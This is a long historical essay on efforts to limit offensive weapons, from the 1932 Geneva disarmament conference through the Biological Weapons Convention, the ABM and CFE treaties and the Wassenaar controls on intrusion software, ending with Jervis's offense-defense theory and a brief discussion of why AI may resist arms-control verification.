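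Cecil himself could not follow the British government's distinction between large and small tanks. The government called large tanks aggressive because they could cross great entrenchments, yet it valued small ones partly because they could cross small entrenchments. If a weapon is offensive when it can overcome the defenses it faces, its classification depends on how strong those defenses are, as some delegations had already said about guns. In the same 1932 debate as Cecil, Lord Ponsonby refused to discuss whether a 10-ton tank was aggressive or defensive. He thought experts could argue about such questions for years.

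Major-General J. F. C. Fuller, a British advocate of armored forces, objected on different grounds. *War and Western Civilization* (1932), The Spectator's review of his book of that name, reports that he opposed qualitative disarmament because he thought it would make future wars long. He believed the tank had shortened the last stage of the World War and saved lives. According to The Straits Times (1934), his slogan was "half an inch of steel to cancel out half an ounce of lead", and he wanted armor to make the offensive stronger than the defensive because he thought this would reduce casualties, cost and destruction.

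Fuller accepted that the tank favored attack but rejected the ban that Cecil based on this. Their disagreement depends on whether a ban would prevent war, because if war came anyway, it would be the long one Fuller feared, and more soldiers would die in the trenches. Hailsham also argued that tanks save lives, but he concluded from this that they were defensive, which confuses protecting a soldier with protecting a country. A tank protects its crew just as well when they are invading a neighbor as when they are defending their own country.

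The idea of classifying weapons as offensive or defensive was therefore sound for a few weapons but not as a general method. Marion Boggs's *Attempts to Define and Limit "Aggressive" Armament in Diplomacy and Strategy* (1941) treats the problem as one of both strategy and diplomacy. Strategy explains why the experts found so many hard cases, but not why so many delegations resolved them in their own favor.

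### Did governments condemn whatever their rivals had?

*Disarmament Imperilled*, a report sent from Geneva in June 1932 and now in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, accuses the experts of this. Within days of the conference adopting Simon's proposal, the British naval expert, Admiral Pound, argued that it did not apply to the sea. British experts defended battleships and French experts defended tanks by arguing that the weapon could not attack without support from other arms and that their country needed it for defense. That argument would excuse almost any weapon, because few can be used to attack without such support.

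The American proposals also favoured the United States. *Disarmament*, an editorial in The Southland Times (1932), observed that the American ban would increase the superiority of American forces over Japanese ones. Hoover's plan for armies would have required little of the United States, as Davies (2004) points out in *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*. Its exemption for troops who kept order at home would have left the American army largely untouched, while France would have had to make large cuts.

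Self-interest doesn't explain everything, however. Hoover offered to scrap hundreds of American tanks and bombers. Britain was willing to abolish submarines, including its own, although with its large surface fleet and extensive merchant shipping it had more to fear from submarines than to gain from them. And the theory that each country simply defends its own weapons can't explain why Cecil and Hailsham, who both wanted Britain to be safe, disagreed about British tanks.

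Delegations seem to have followed their national interests where the criteria left the answer open. The experts could calculate which gun would destroy a given thickness of concrete, and delegations with very different armies accepted the result. But no calculation could settle whether a battleship was "specifically offensive", so each delegation could give the answer its navy preferred without saying anything plainly false.

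### The Versailles list

The conference could start from the list of weapons that the victors had forbidden Germany in 1919. The Versailles treaty's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919), which the Nuremberg Trials Project reproduces, prohibited Germany from making or importing tanks, armored cars and poison gas. It also forbade an air force, submarines and any replacement battleship above 10,000 tons. It limited the army to 100,000 men, to be used only for keeping order and controlling the frontiers.

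Germany could argue that the victors had already decided in the Treaty of Versailles which weapons were aggressive. But the treaty's military clauses covered more than offensive arms. They also required Germany to dismantle its fortifications west of the Rhine and for 50 km east of it, which were clearly defensive. They ended conscription, dissolved the General Staff and barred even universities and shooting clubs from military training. The victors wanted Germany to be weak, which meant limiting its ability to defend itself as well as to attack.

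Germany had a better argument in the opening sentence of Part V, where it accepted the limits to make possible "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations". Cecil opposed German rearmament, but he thought that this and similar assurances obliged the other powers to disarm too. In his view, they did not have to match Germany's numbers exactly, but Germany was entitled to the same rules.

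The experts were supposed to be answering a technical question, but each answer would also help decide whether Germany could rearm, which made every classification politically difficult. Britain would have to give up its battleships if it admitted they were offensive, but proving them defensive would give Germany a reason to build its own. *Disarmament Imperilled* argued in 1932 that Germany could now claim a moral right to use the British, French and American experts' arguments for itself.

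### French security and German equality

France wanted new security guarantees before it disarmed, but neither Britain nor the United States would offer more than consultation. Davies recounts that in 1919 France dropped its demand to occupy the Rhineland permanently, in return for an American and British promise to help if Germany attacked without provocation. The US Senate failed to ratify the treaty, and Britain then withdrew its promise too. By 1932, French intelligence knew that Germany was training pilots in the Soviet Union and secretly acquiring forbidden weapons.

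The best test of whether a definition of offensive weapons mattered is an offer that the German chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, made in April 1932. Brüning proposed to double the German army to 200,000 men and halve the soldiers' term of service. Germany would keep the existing restrictions on its "offensive" weapons if every other country accepted them too. The American secretary of state and the British prime minister thought this could be the basis of a settlement. The Treaty of Versailles already listed the restricted weapons, so the experts did not need to classify any.

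André Tardieu, who led the French government, did not come to Geneva to discuss the offer. On April 28 he sent word that he had laryngitis. The conference had given the expert commissions their question only six days earlier, and they would not report for weeks, so the failure of the classification cannot have stopped this deal. Davies considers the offer unfair to France, which would have lost its heavy weapons while the German army doubled, and would have got nothing for its security in return. That seems right, and it supports the view that the dispute was about power rather than definitions.

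Davies describes how historians disagree about who was to blame and when the last chance passed. Major-General Temperley, who was at Geneva with the British delegation, blamed France above all. John Wheeler-Bennett, an early chronicler of the conference, thought hopes for it were fading once Tardieu stayed away. Philip Noel-Baker, who assisted the conference's president, saw another opportunity in Hoover's plan and blamed Britain for killing it. F. P. Walters, a historian of the League, thought the conference was doomed once Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. Dick Richardson and Carolyn Kitching trace the failure back furthest, to the British cabinet's decision in December 1931 to offer no new guarantees in Europe. Davies himself argues that France eventually conceded more than any other great power.

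The wording of a definition is not decisive in any of these accounts. But the quarrel between France and Germany cannot explain the whole failure. Britain, the United States and Japan disagreed about submarines and aircraft carriers for reasons that had little to do with that quarrel, so the naval experts would still have been unable to agree if France and Germany had settled their differences.

### Limits without the label

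The great naval powers had already limited ships without asking which were offensive. The Washington treaty of 1922 capped capital ships at 35,000 tons and their guns at 16 inches, and it gave each navy a quota. A capital ship counted against the quota whether its owner meant to blockade a rival or protect its own trade. In 1930 the London treaty extended limits to smaller warships of the United States, Britain and Japan. The Spectator (1932) reported that by 1932 the United States and Britain had 15 capital ships each and Japan had 9.

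A ship's size and guns are much easier to check than its purpose, but numerical limits encourage designers to build right up to them, as Germany did with its pocket battleships. Cecil feared that lowering the maximum size only part of the way from 35,000 to 10,000 tons would start a new competition in ships between those sizes. Quotas also require rivals to agree on how strong each should be. French officers had told Cecil that counting aircraft made the British air force look weaker than it was.

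Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982) concludes that the naval treaties did not stop naval rivalry, but let Britain yield its supremacy at sea to the United States with little friction, because both governments could call the result "parity". Hall thinks the system was vulnerable because it did not cover every region or every type of weapon. France and Italy, for example, had not joined the London limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

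A country could challenge its naval quota without disputing the definition of a battleship. In May 1933 Cecil told the Lords that the official Japanese news agency had said Japan's naval obligations needed reconsidering because Manchukuo, the state Japan had set up in occupied Manchuria, would require its own fleet. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty, and naval limitation ended in 1936.

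Britain tried the numerical approach on land and in the air in March 1933. Ramsay MacDonald, the prime minister, had found the conference close to collapse, its work "somewhat lost" in details, as he told the House of Commons in Hansard (1933). The draft he brought to Geneva filled in many of the missing figures. They are in the League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933):

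| | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| **Soldiers in Europe** | 200,000 each for Germany, France, Italy and Poland; 500,000 for the Soviet Union |
| **Soldiers overseas** | 200,000 more for France; 50,000 more for Italy; none for Germany |
| **New mobile guns** | 105 mm |
| **Existing mobile guns** | 155 mm, until replaced |
| **Tanks** | 16 tons |
| **Military aircraft** | 500 each for Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States; 3 tons empty weight, with some exceptions |
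| **Warships** | Washington and London limits stay, with a new conference in 1935 |

The draft also defined a tank as an armored and armed vehicle designed to cross broken ground, "usually" on tracks. The word "usually" kept the boundary between tanks and armored cars as vague as the experts had left it. But the boundary mattered less under a limit of 16 tons, because the hardest vehicles to classify were light ones. Britain postponed that problem by leaving tanks below 16 tons for later negotiation.

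Some of the search for offensive weapons survived in the draft. Its figures for guns and tanks came from the previous year's arguments about what could break a defense, and it would have abolished bombing from the air except for "police purposes" in outlying regions. But a government could now accept a 105 mm limit without admitting that a 155 mm gun was an aggressor's weapon. On March 27 the conference's General Commission unanimously took the draft as the basis for its discussions, though every delegation kept the right to propose changes.

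The draft failed over the same quarrel as Brüning's offer. In June France agreed to its main provisions on condition that the system of supervision run for four years before any reductions. After that France would start destroying its heavy weapons and cut its forces to 200,000. A trial was a reasonable request given how Germany had evaded the Versailles limits, but Temperley compared it to releasing a convict on probation and thought Germany was bound to refuse. Britain accepted the French condition on September 22, and on October 14 Germany left both the conference and the League.

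On the same day, UPI (1933) reported, Germany said it would destroy its last machine gun and demobilize its last soldier if other nations did the same. Its foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, blamed the British for abandoning their own plan, according to Papers Past's *Germany and Geneva*. He was partly right, since Britain had changed the terms. But Hitler was already preparing for a war of conquest, as German History in Documents and Images' *Foreign Minister Konstantin von Neurath Justifies Germany's Withdrawal* explains, and he presented the withdrawal as a protest against humiliation. The conference adjourned for the last time in June 1934 without a treaty.

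The British draft comes close to testing the rival explanations. It removed the argument over the word "offensive", and delegations that had spent the previous spring disagreeing about tanks were willing to discuss it. The draft still collapsed within seven months. Bad definitions had wasted time and given governments an excuse for not agreeing, but fixing them would not have produced a treaty.

### If the conference had adopted the bans

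If the powers had agreed in 1932 to scrap heavy mobile guns, tanks and bombers, France would have lost far more of its strength than Germany, which had few of these weapons. If Germany had then rearmed in secret, as it was already doing, it would have started closer to equality with France than it actually did. A ban without inspection could therefore have helped the state that advocates most wanted to restrain. With inspection, the other powers might have caught Germany early, but they would still have had to decide how to respond, and they had not stopped Germany when they caught it evading the Versailles limits.

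It is easier to defend Cecil's more modest claim that an army without heavy guns, tanks or bombers would have found it harder to make a sudden attack on a fortified neighbor. We don't know how long this would have lasted. The experts estimated that factories could improvise tanks within weeks, but good tanks, heavy guns and trained crews take much longer. No one can show that frontiers would have become almost impenetrable, as Liddell Hart predicted, and scholars still argue about how far tanks decided the outcome in 1940.

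There is some evidence that the label led one country to limit its own weapons. Early in 1940 the US Army urgently asked Congress for 166 airplanes and got 57, none of them four-engine bombers. An Army history hosted by the digital library ibiblio records an opponent's explanation that such bombers were "aggressive" weapons, not defensive ones. No rival had to give up bombers in return, so the decision lacked the mutual restraint on which the case for qualitative disarmament depended.

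An agreement might have mattered most for its effect on German politics. President Hindenburg dismissed Chancellor Brüning on May 30, 1932, a month after Tardieu stayed away from Geneva, and Wheeler-Bennett connected the two events. If Brüning had won equal treatment for Germany, he would have had an achievement to show voters who were turning to the Nazis. But no one can know whether that would have kept him in office, or whether a French government could have survived signing the deal.

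## How have later agreements handled technology that serves both attack and defense?

After the Second World War, governments tried other ways to limit technology that serves both attack and defense. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 sorts germs by why a state keeps them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed the same year, limited missile defenses because they could make attacking safer. A 1990 treaty on armed forces in Europe classified weapons mostly by physical features such as weight and caliber. Export controls from 2013 tried to identify hacking tools by what they were designed to do.

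### Germs and the general purpose criterion

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned germ warfare but allowed states to develop and stockpile the weapons. Many kept offensive programs as a deterrent, and *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), by the US security nonprofit NTI, lists this loophole as one reason for the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention took effect in March 1975, according to the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention*, and had 189 member states by May 2025, according to *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*.

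Vaccine makers need dangerous germs, so the convention could not simply ban them. Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or keep germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". This is a **general purpose criterion**, a treaty rule that bans a material or tool for all purposes except listed peaceful or protective ones. A second clause bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use germs for hostile purposes.

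Under this rule, a vaccine laboratory may keep a few grams of anthrax bacteria but not a ton, because no vaccine program needs that much. Legality depends on the owner's intention, but type and quantity give outsiders some evidence of it. The convention has no list of banned germs, so it also covers germs that nobody has made yet. NTI says the definition was made broad on purpose so that advances in biology would not make it obsolete. The convention also covers what states make and keep in peacetime, unlike the prohibition that the chemical committee drafted in 1932.

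The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the start and built the largest secret biological weapons program in history, hiding much of it in an organization that supposedly made civilian medical products. The convention plainly banned this program but had no inspectors to find it, so better wording would not have stopped it.

The word "protective" has caused a different kind of dispute. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* contrasts measures such as equipping hospitals and tracking epidemics with "threat assessment", in which scientists explore ways to turn a germ into a weapon so that they can develop countermeasures. The article finds a wide gray area between banned and permitted work.

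Press reports in September 2001 revealed several American projects of this kind. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. A Pentagon agency had built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same, and had made harmless bacteria in it. The government also planned to reproduce a Russian strain of anthrax that might defeat the American vaccine. Officials called the projects defensive, and they may have been sincere. But the United States would probably not have accepted that explanation from another country that had secretly built the bomblet.

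The gray area mattered more as biodefense grew. In *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004), Tucker reported that US spending on civilian biodefense was $414 million at the time of the 2001 attacks, and that the government had requested about $7.6 billion for 2005. The new money drew thousands of academic scientists into research on dangerous germs. Even if all of them worked on protection, a foreign government would have had trouble confirming it, which created a security dilemma.

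In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would put biodefense and trade secrets at risk. The convention still has no system for checking compliance. But the general purpose criterion does not rule out inspection, since the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses much the same criterion and its inspectors visit chemical plants.

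### Why two rivals limited missile defense

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is designed to defend against nuclear missiles by shooting them down, and its owner may want it only for protection. According to Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, in 1967 US defense secretary Robert McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defense could provoke an arms race and even a first strike against the country that built it. Kosygin rejected the argument, but five years later the two governments signed a treaty based on it.

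Suppose two rivals have 1,000 missiles each, and one builds a shield that can stop 100. If the other rival strikes first and launches all its missiles, 900 get through and the shield has hardly helped. But if the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 900 of its rival's missiles on the ground, the rival can fire back only 100, and the shield stops them all. The shield is therefore much more useful to a country that attacks first than to one that waits.

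The rival can work this out too, and it cannot rely on the owner's good intentions. It may build more missiles to overwhelm the shield, which is the arms race McNamara described. Or it may fire in a crisis before it loses its missiles, or even before the shield is finished. Without shields, each side knows that the other could retaliate, so neither gains by striking first. The preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) therefore presents limits on defenses as a way to curb the race in offensive arms and make nuclear war less likely.

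The treaty allowed each country two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains that the sites had to be at least 1,300 km apart so that they could not grow into a regional or national shield. The same interceptor could be stabilizing near missiles, where it protected a country's ability to retaliate, and dangerous near cities, where it protected the country from retaliation. The site around the capital fits this logic less well, but the Soviet Union was already building one around Moscow. The two countries later reduced the limit to one site each.

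Radar was harder to sort, because a large radar that warns of an attack may also guide interceptors. The treaty allowed new warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, where they would be badly placed to guide a defense of the interior. In the 1980s the United States found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but admitted in 1989 that it violated the treaty. The United States could tell from satellite images where the radar was and which way it faced, so the argument did not depend on knowing its operators' intentions.

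According to Dawn's *The ABM Treaty*, either side could leave with six months' notice if it decided that the treaty "jeopardized its supreme interests". President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, saying that the treaty kept the United States from protecting itself against missiles from terrorists or hostile smaller states. The treaty ended in June 2002, and the United States began building a missile defense site in Alaska that it would have banned.

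McNamara's argument had assumed two large nuclear rivals. A thin shield against a country with a handful of missiles does not threaten a large rival in the same way, but Russia could not be sure that the shield would stay thin. The treaty had kept missile defenses small for thirty years. It did much less to curb offensive arms, since the United States and the Soviet Union both went on to put several warheads on each missile.

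This case complicates the argument for differential development. A funder who supported any technology designed for defense would have supported a national missile shield, which by McNamara's reasoning could have made nuclear war more likely.

### Counting tanks in Europe

From 1973, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact negotiated over cuts to their forces in Europe without result (the Federation of American Scientists hosts a history of the talks). NATO wanted both alliances to end up with equal forces, while the Warsaw Pact wanted both to make equal cuts, which would have preserved its lead. In 1986 the Pact had about 5.3 million troops in Europe to NATO's 3.7 million. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, then conceded that the side with more forces should cut more and that inspectors should check the cuts. The two alliances reached an agreement within a few years.

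NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in November 1990. One aim listed in its preamble, as printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), is to eliminate the ability to launch a surprise attack or start a large offensive. The 1932 conference had a similar aim. But the CFE negotiators chose five classes of equipment that such an attack needs and gave both alliances the same ceiling for each class. As in the interwar naval treaties, the limits did not depend on what an owner meant to do with its weapons.

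The table combines the treaty's definitions with holdings and required cuts from the Federation of American Scientists' *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*. NATO's cuts exceed what the ceilings required because its members set themselves lower limits.

| Class | What counted, in short | Ceiling for each alliance | NATO's holdings in 1990 (required cut) | Warsaw Pact's holdings in 1990 (required cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
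| **Battle tanks** | At least 16.5 tonnes empty, with a fully rotating gun of at least 75 mm | 20,000 | 25,091 (5,949) | 33,191 (13,191) |
| **Armored combat vehicles** | Armored troop carriers, and other armored vehicles of at least 6 tonnes with a gun of at least 75 mm | 30,000 | 34,453 (4,631) | 42,949 (12,949) |
| **Artillery** | Guns, howitzers, mortars and rocket launchers of at least 100 mm | 20,000 | 20,620 (2,334) | 26,953 (6,953) |
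| **Combat aircraft** | Armed and equipped to engage targets, plus other military versions of the same models | 6,800 | 5,939 (0) | 8,372 (1,572) |
| **Attack helicopters** | Equipped with guided weapons and an aiming system for them | 2,000 | 1,736 (0) | 1,701 (0) |

The experts of 1932 had found no precise line between a tank and an armored car. The CFE negotiators drew one at 16.5 tonnes, but its exact position mattered less because lighter armored vehicles fell into another class with its own ceiling. A 15-tonne tank built to escape the definition, for example, would have counted as a "heavy armament combat vehicle", and each alliance could have only 1,500 of those. The treaty's artillery threshold of 100 mm was about where Germany had wanted a ban to start in 1932, but the treaty limited the number of guns above it instead of banning them.

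Other rules in the treaty made a sudden attack harder without classifying tanks as offensive or defensive. Each alliance could keep no more than 16,500 of its 20,000 tanks in active units and had to store the rest. The two alliances together could have only 15,000 tanks in the zone around Germany, and no single country could have much more than a third of the total in any class of weapon. The treaty also limited vehicles that carry and lay bridges, which an advancing army needs to cross rivers.

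The old argument about classifying weapons as offensive or defensive returned when negotiators discussed aircraft. The Warsaw Pact, which had over 2,000 more land-based combat aircraft than NATO, wanted to define them by mission. That would have left out interceptors, the fighters that shoot down attacking planes, which it considered defensive. NATO wanted to count anything that could fly and deliver munitions, and warned that an exception based on mission would create "a legal hiding place". The dispute was so serious that in September 1990 the US secretary of state, James Baker, said the treaty might have to leave aircraft out.

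The treaty's definition mostly follows NATO's, but the Soviet Union won concessions on numbers. One country could have up to 5,150 combat aircraft, and a separate declaration allowed each alliance another 430 land-based naval aircraft. The two sides could compromise on a number, but it is hard to see how they could have compromised on whether an interceptor is defensive.

Classifying weapons by who owned them turned out to be as easy to exploit as classifying them by mission. When the countries exchanged data at the signing, the Soviet Union omitted more than 6,000 items from its count because they belonged to units such as naval infantry and coastal defense. The Soviet government later made binding statements to settle the dispute, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*.

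The reductions were large. The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* puts them at more than 52,000 pieces of equipment from 1992 through 2008, with some 6,000 inspections. Graef, in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, says the treaty contributed to the destruction of more than 70,000 pieces, but notes that estimates vary with the period chosen.

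The treaty broke down over politics. It had divided Europe between two alliances, and one of them dissolved before the treaty took effect. In 1999 the members agreed on a new version with national limits, but NATO countries refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia stopped implementing the original treaty in December 2007 and left in November 2023, and NATO's members then suspended it. By 2007 the ceilings hardly restrained anyone: Russia reported 23,266 pieces of equipment against a limit of 28,216, and NATO's members had 61,281 against 101,697. Europe mainly lost the inspections and data exchanges, which mattered a good deal in the years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

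The CFE Treaty succeeded partly because it avoided the label "offensive", but the British draft of 1933 had also avoided it and failed. According to the encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty*, the treaty mostly cut Soviet forces, which would have been inconceivable if the Cold War had not been nearly over. Gorbachev was willing to give up a military advantage, and no great power at Geneva had made a comparable offer that its rivals would accept.

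### Export controls on "intrusion software"

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2013) that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Each member then controls exports of the listed items under its own laws. In December 2013 the group added "intrusion software" to its dual-use list because its members were worried about companies selling spyware to governments, some of which used it against dissidents and journalists.

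To count as intrusion software, software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to either extract or change data, or change the normal path of a program so that the program would run instructions from outside. The group controlled the systems and programs used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

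Security researchers objected that this described their ordinary work. Most exploits work by making a program run instructions from outside, so the definition covered an exploit that proves a flaw is real as well as one that steals data. A researcher who explained such an exploit to a software company in another country might be exporting controlled knowledge, and would have to wait for a license while the flaw stayed open. Companies hired to test networks by attacking them also use tools that generate and deliver exploits. Because the controls exempted published information, a researcher could post an exploit publicly, where criminals could see it, but might need a license to send it privately to the company that could fix the flaw.

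In May 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the controls and received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands of licenses. The United States dropped the proposal and asked the other members to renegotiate the text, which took until December 2017.

The new text exempted technical knowledge shared for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". It defined vulnerability disclosure as reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or analyzing the flaw with them, in order to resolve it. The members also replaced "operation" of intrusion software and "communication with" it with the narrower phrase "command and control", which better describes how a spyware operator runs infected phones. And they exempted programs that only deliver software updates, as long as the programs operate with the permission of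 the device's owner or administrator.

The 2013 controls relied on technical design, which could not separate a researcher's exploit from a spy's. The 2017 changes also considered why knowledge is shared, who receives it and whether the device's owner has agreed. This meant most defenders did not need a license to report a flaw, but it made the controls depend more on facts that an exporter can misstate. Some commercial tools for testing networks could still need a license. Israel, home of the spyware company NSO Group, was not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, although it based its own export controls on the arrangement's lists.

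### Detection and disclosure

Governments could count tanks and inspect chemical plants, but not inspect germ laboratories. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe offer an explanation. An agreement has to reveal enough to catch a cheater without letting inspectors learn other secrets, and they argue that two features of a technology determine how hard this is.

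One is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which they, like Hickey, call distinguishability. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Inspectors have to look more closely when the difference is harder to see.

The other feature is integration, meaning how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely a country uses a technology, the more it risks revealing to inspectors. Inspectors at a drone factory may learn about weapons that the agreement does not cover and about valuable commercial products, while inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's tanks or its car industry.

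If a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely used, inspectors have to look closely, but letting them do so is too risky for the country being inspected. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". They tested the idea on 24 weapons technologies, splitting some into periods for a total of 29 cases.

| Can observers tell military from civilian uses? | How widely used? | Examples | Cases with an agreement |
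|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes** | Narrowly | Long-range rockets since 1970 | 2 of 2 |
| **Yes** | Widely | Warships, armored vehicles, artillery, aircraft | 16 of 16, three of them imposed on defeated countries |
| **No** | Narrowly | Nuclear technology, early rockets | 3 of 6 |
| **No** | Widely | Cyber weapons, recent drones, space technology since 1970 | 1 of 5 |

The cases that changed over time are the most persuasive, because more of the politics stayed constant. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections of both, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centers. US intelligence could easily tell them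 apart, the Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

Space technology became harder to regulate as its uses grew. Early satellites had few uses, and their purposes were fairly clear, so the United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 without any provision for inspection. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. The Reagan administration concluded in a 1984 report that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that inspections could reveal sensitive information about other American systems. Three rounds of talks failed. Relations between the two countries were also poor for much of this time, but they still signed an agreement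 on missiles in June 1979, while the satellite talks were stalled.

The theory helps explain the CFE treaty. Governments at Geneva could not agree whether tanks were offensive, but tanks were clearly military, and governments only need to agree on that to count them in a treaty. The treaty still restricted when and where inspectors could go, because armies use tanks and aircraft alongside so much else.

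Vaynman and Volpe's account is less convincing on biological and chemical weapons. They give modern biological and chemical technology the same ratings: hard to distinguish, narrowly used by armies and widely used in industry. Yet they put biology in the dead zone and chemistry outside it, with nuclear technology. The ratings therefore cannot explain why only the chemical treaty has inspectors. Some other difference must matter, perhaps that an army needs a much larger stock of chemicals than of germs, which can be grown from a vial.

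Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They think military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, with any signs of their purpose buried in code. To determine a system's purpose, inspectors would need access to its inner workings. But armies and companies will use AI for so many things that this access could expose other weapons and commercial products, so governments will refuse it. Vaynman and Volpe predict that this will remain true even after governments understand what military AI can do.

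That prediction is plausible, but it goes beyond the evidence. Vaynman and Volpe deliberately left out technologies that only improve other weapons, and they describe AI as one of these. Only five of their cases are in the dead zone, and one of those is motor vehicles, which governments had little reason to ban. Rockets also show that a technology can stop being a hard case if its military and civilian versions diverge. This may not happen with AI, and a general-purpose model that can do both military and civilian work makes it less likely.

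They suggest that governments limit behavior instead of technology, since others can often observe the effects of an action even when they cannot inspect the system behind it. A rule against attacking hospitals' computers, for example, would not require anyone to classify the software. They acknowledge that other governments could respond only after the damage is done, which may be tolerable when an attack shuts down a network for a day but much less so when it releases a disease.

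## Does offense-defense theory supply a workable test?

The experts at Geneva had to sort weapons without a theory of what makes a weapon offensive. Political scientists have since developed offense-defense theory, which is about how easy attacking is compared with defending, and whether this affects how states arm and fight. Much of it builds on the 1978 article in which Jervis used the British navy to explain the security dilemma. If the theory could rate a single capability, funders and treaty negotiators would have the test that the Geneva experts lacked.

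### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis combines the offense-defense balance with distinguishability to get four possible worlds, which he illustrates with imagined nuclear standoffs.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell them apart** | "Doubly dangerous": each side relies on vulnerable missiles aimed at the other's missiles | A milder security dilemma: each side relies on well-protected missiles on land |
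| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible: each side relies on missile submarines that the other can hunt down | "Doubly stable": each side relies on missile submarines that the other cannot find |

When attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons look alike, a peaceful state has to buy the same arms as an aggressor, and attacking may be the best way to keep what it has. Arms races are likely, and a crisis easily turns into a war. Jervis thinks Europe before 1914 came close to this, largely because governments misjudged their own technology. They had watched Prussia win wars quickly and easily and expected the next war to go the same way, so each side believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization. He admits that they had got through several earlier crises without war, which his theory cannot easily explain.

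Most of history, in his view, fits the case where offensive and defensive weapons look alike but defense has the advantage. Fortifications make attacking harder, but armies and mobile guns usually support them, and those can also invade. A state that arms itself still alarms its neighbors, but it gains more safety than they lose. Suppose one dollar of defense offsets two dollars of attack. If a state adds $100 million to its forces, its rival can answer with $50 million and the state can answer that with $25 million, so the race dies out. If attack had the same advantage, the responses would grow to $200 million and then $400 million.

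If attack has the advantage but states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, peaceful states can buy defenses that threaten nobody, and they get a warning when a neighbor starts buying offensive weapons. But they may not be able to afford enough defense, and if attack is much cheaper, even a peaceful state may decide to strike first.

In the safest world, defense has the advantage and offensive weapons are recognizable. A peaceful state has no reason to buy them, and an aggressor reveals its intentions if it does. Jervis, the theory's founder, had trouble placing its best-known case, Europe before the First World War. He says that Europe would have been in this safest world in the first decade of the twentieth century if its leaders had understood the available technology, because France and Germany could both have made themselves secure behind strong defenses. This is hard to reconcile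 with his remark, a few pages earlier, that nobody could have told offensive forces from defensive ones in Europe for most of the period between 1871 and 1914. Judged by what governments believed, the same years also come close to his most dangerous world.

### Can an observer tell the difference?

According to Jervis's test, a purely defensive weapon can keep an enemy out of your territory but cannot enter the enemy's. Fortifications, fixed guns and systems that warn of an attack all pass. The wide gauge of Russia's railways also passes, because it made it harder for a neighbor's army to supply an invasion, though it made a Russian invasion of that neighbor harder to supply too. Weapons that depend on surprise, by contrast, are almost always offensive.

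The test is hard to apply to weapons that can move. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses that covered the battlefield, even though anti-aircraft missiles look defensive because they have to wait for enemy planes. Even a fort can help an aggressor. Jervis cites Churchill's account of a German foreign minister who said in 1936 that the countries of Central Europe would change their policies once German fortifications kept France out, since Germany would then be freer to threaten its eastern neighbors.

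Nuclear missiles show how a change in design can make offensive and defensive weapons easier to tell apart. A land-based missile could destroy a rival's cities in retaliation or its missiles in a first strike, so rivals could learn little about a government's plans from its buying more of them. Submarine missiles in the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they were poor weapons for destroying other submarines. A government planning a first strike would also have needed forces for hunting submarines, which a peaceful government could do without. But those forces were not purely offensive, because navies also hunted submarines to protect their merchant ships.

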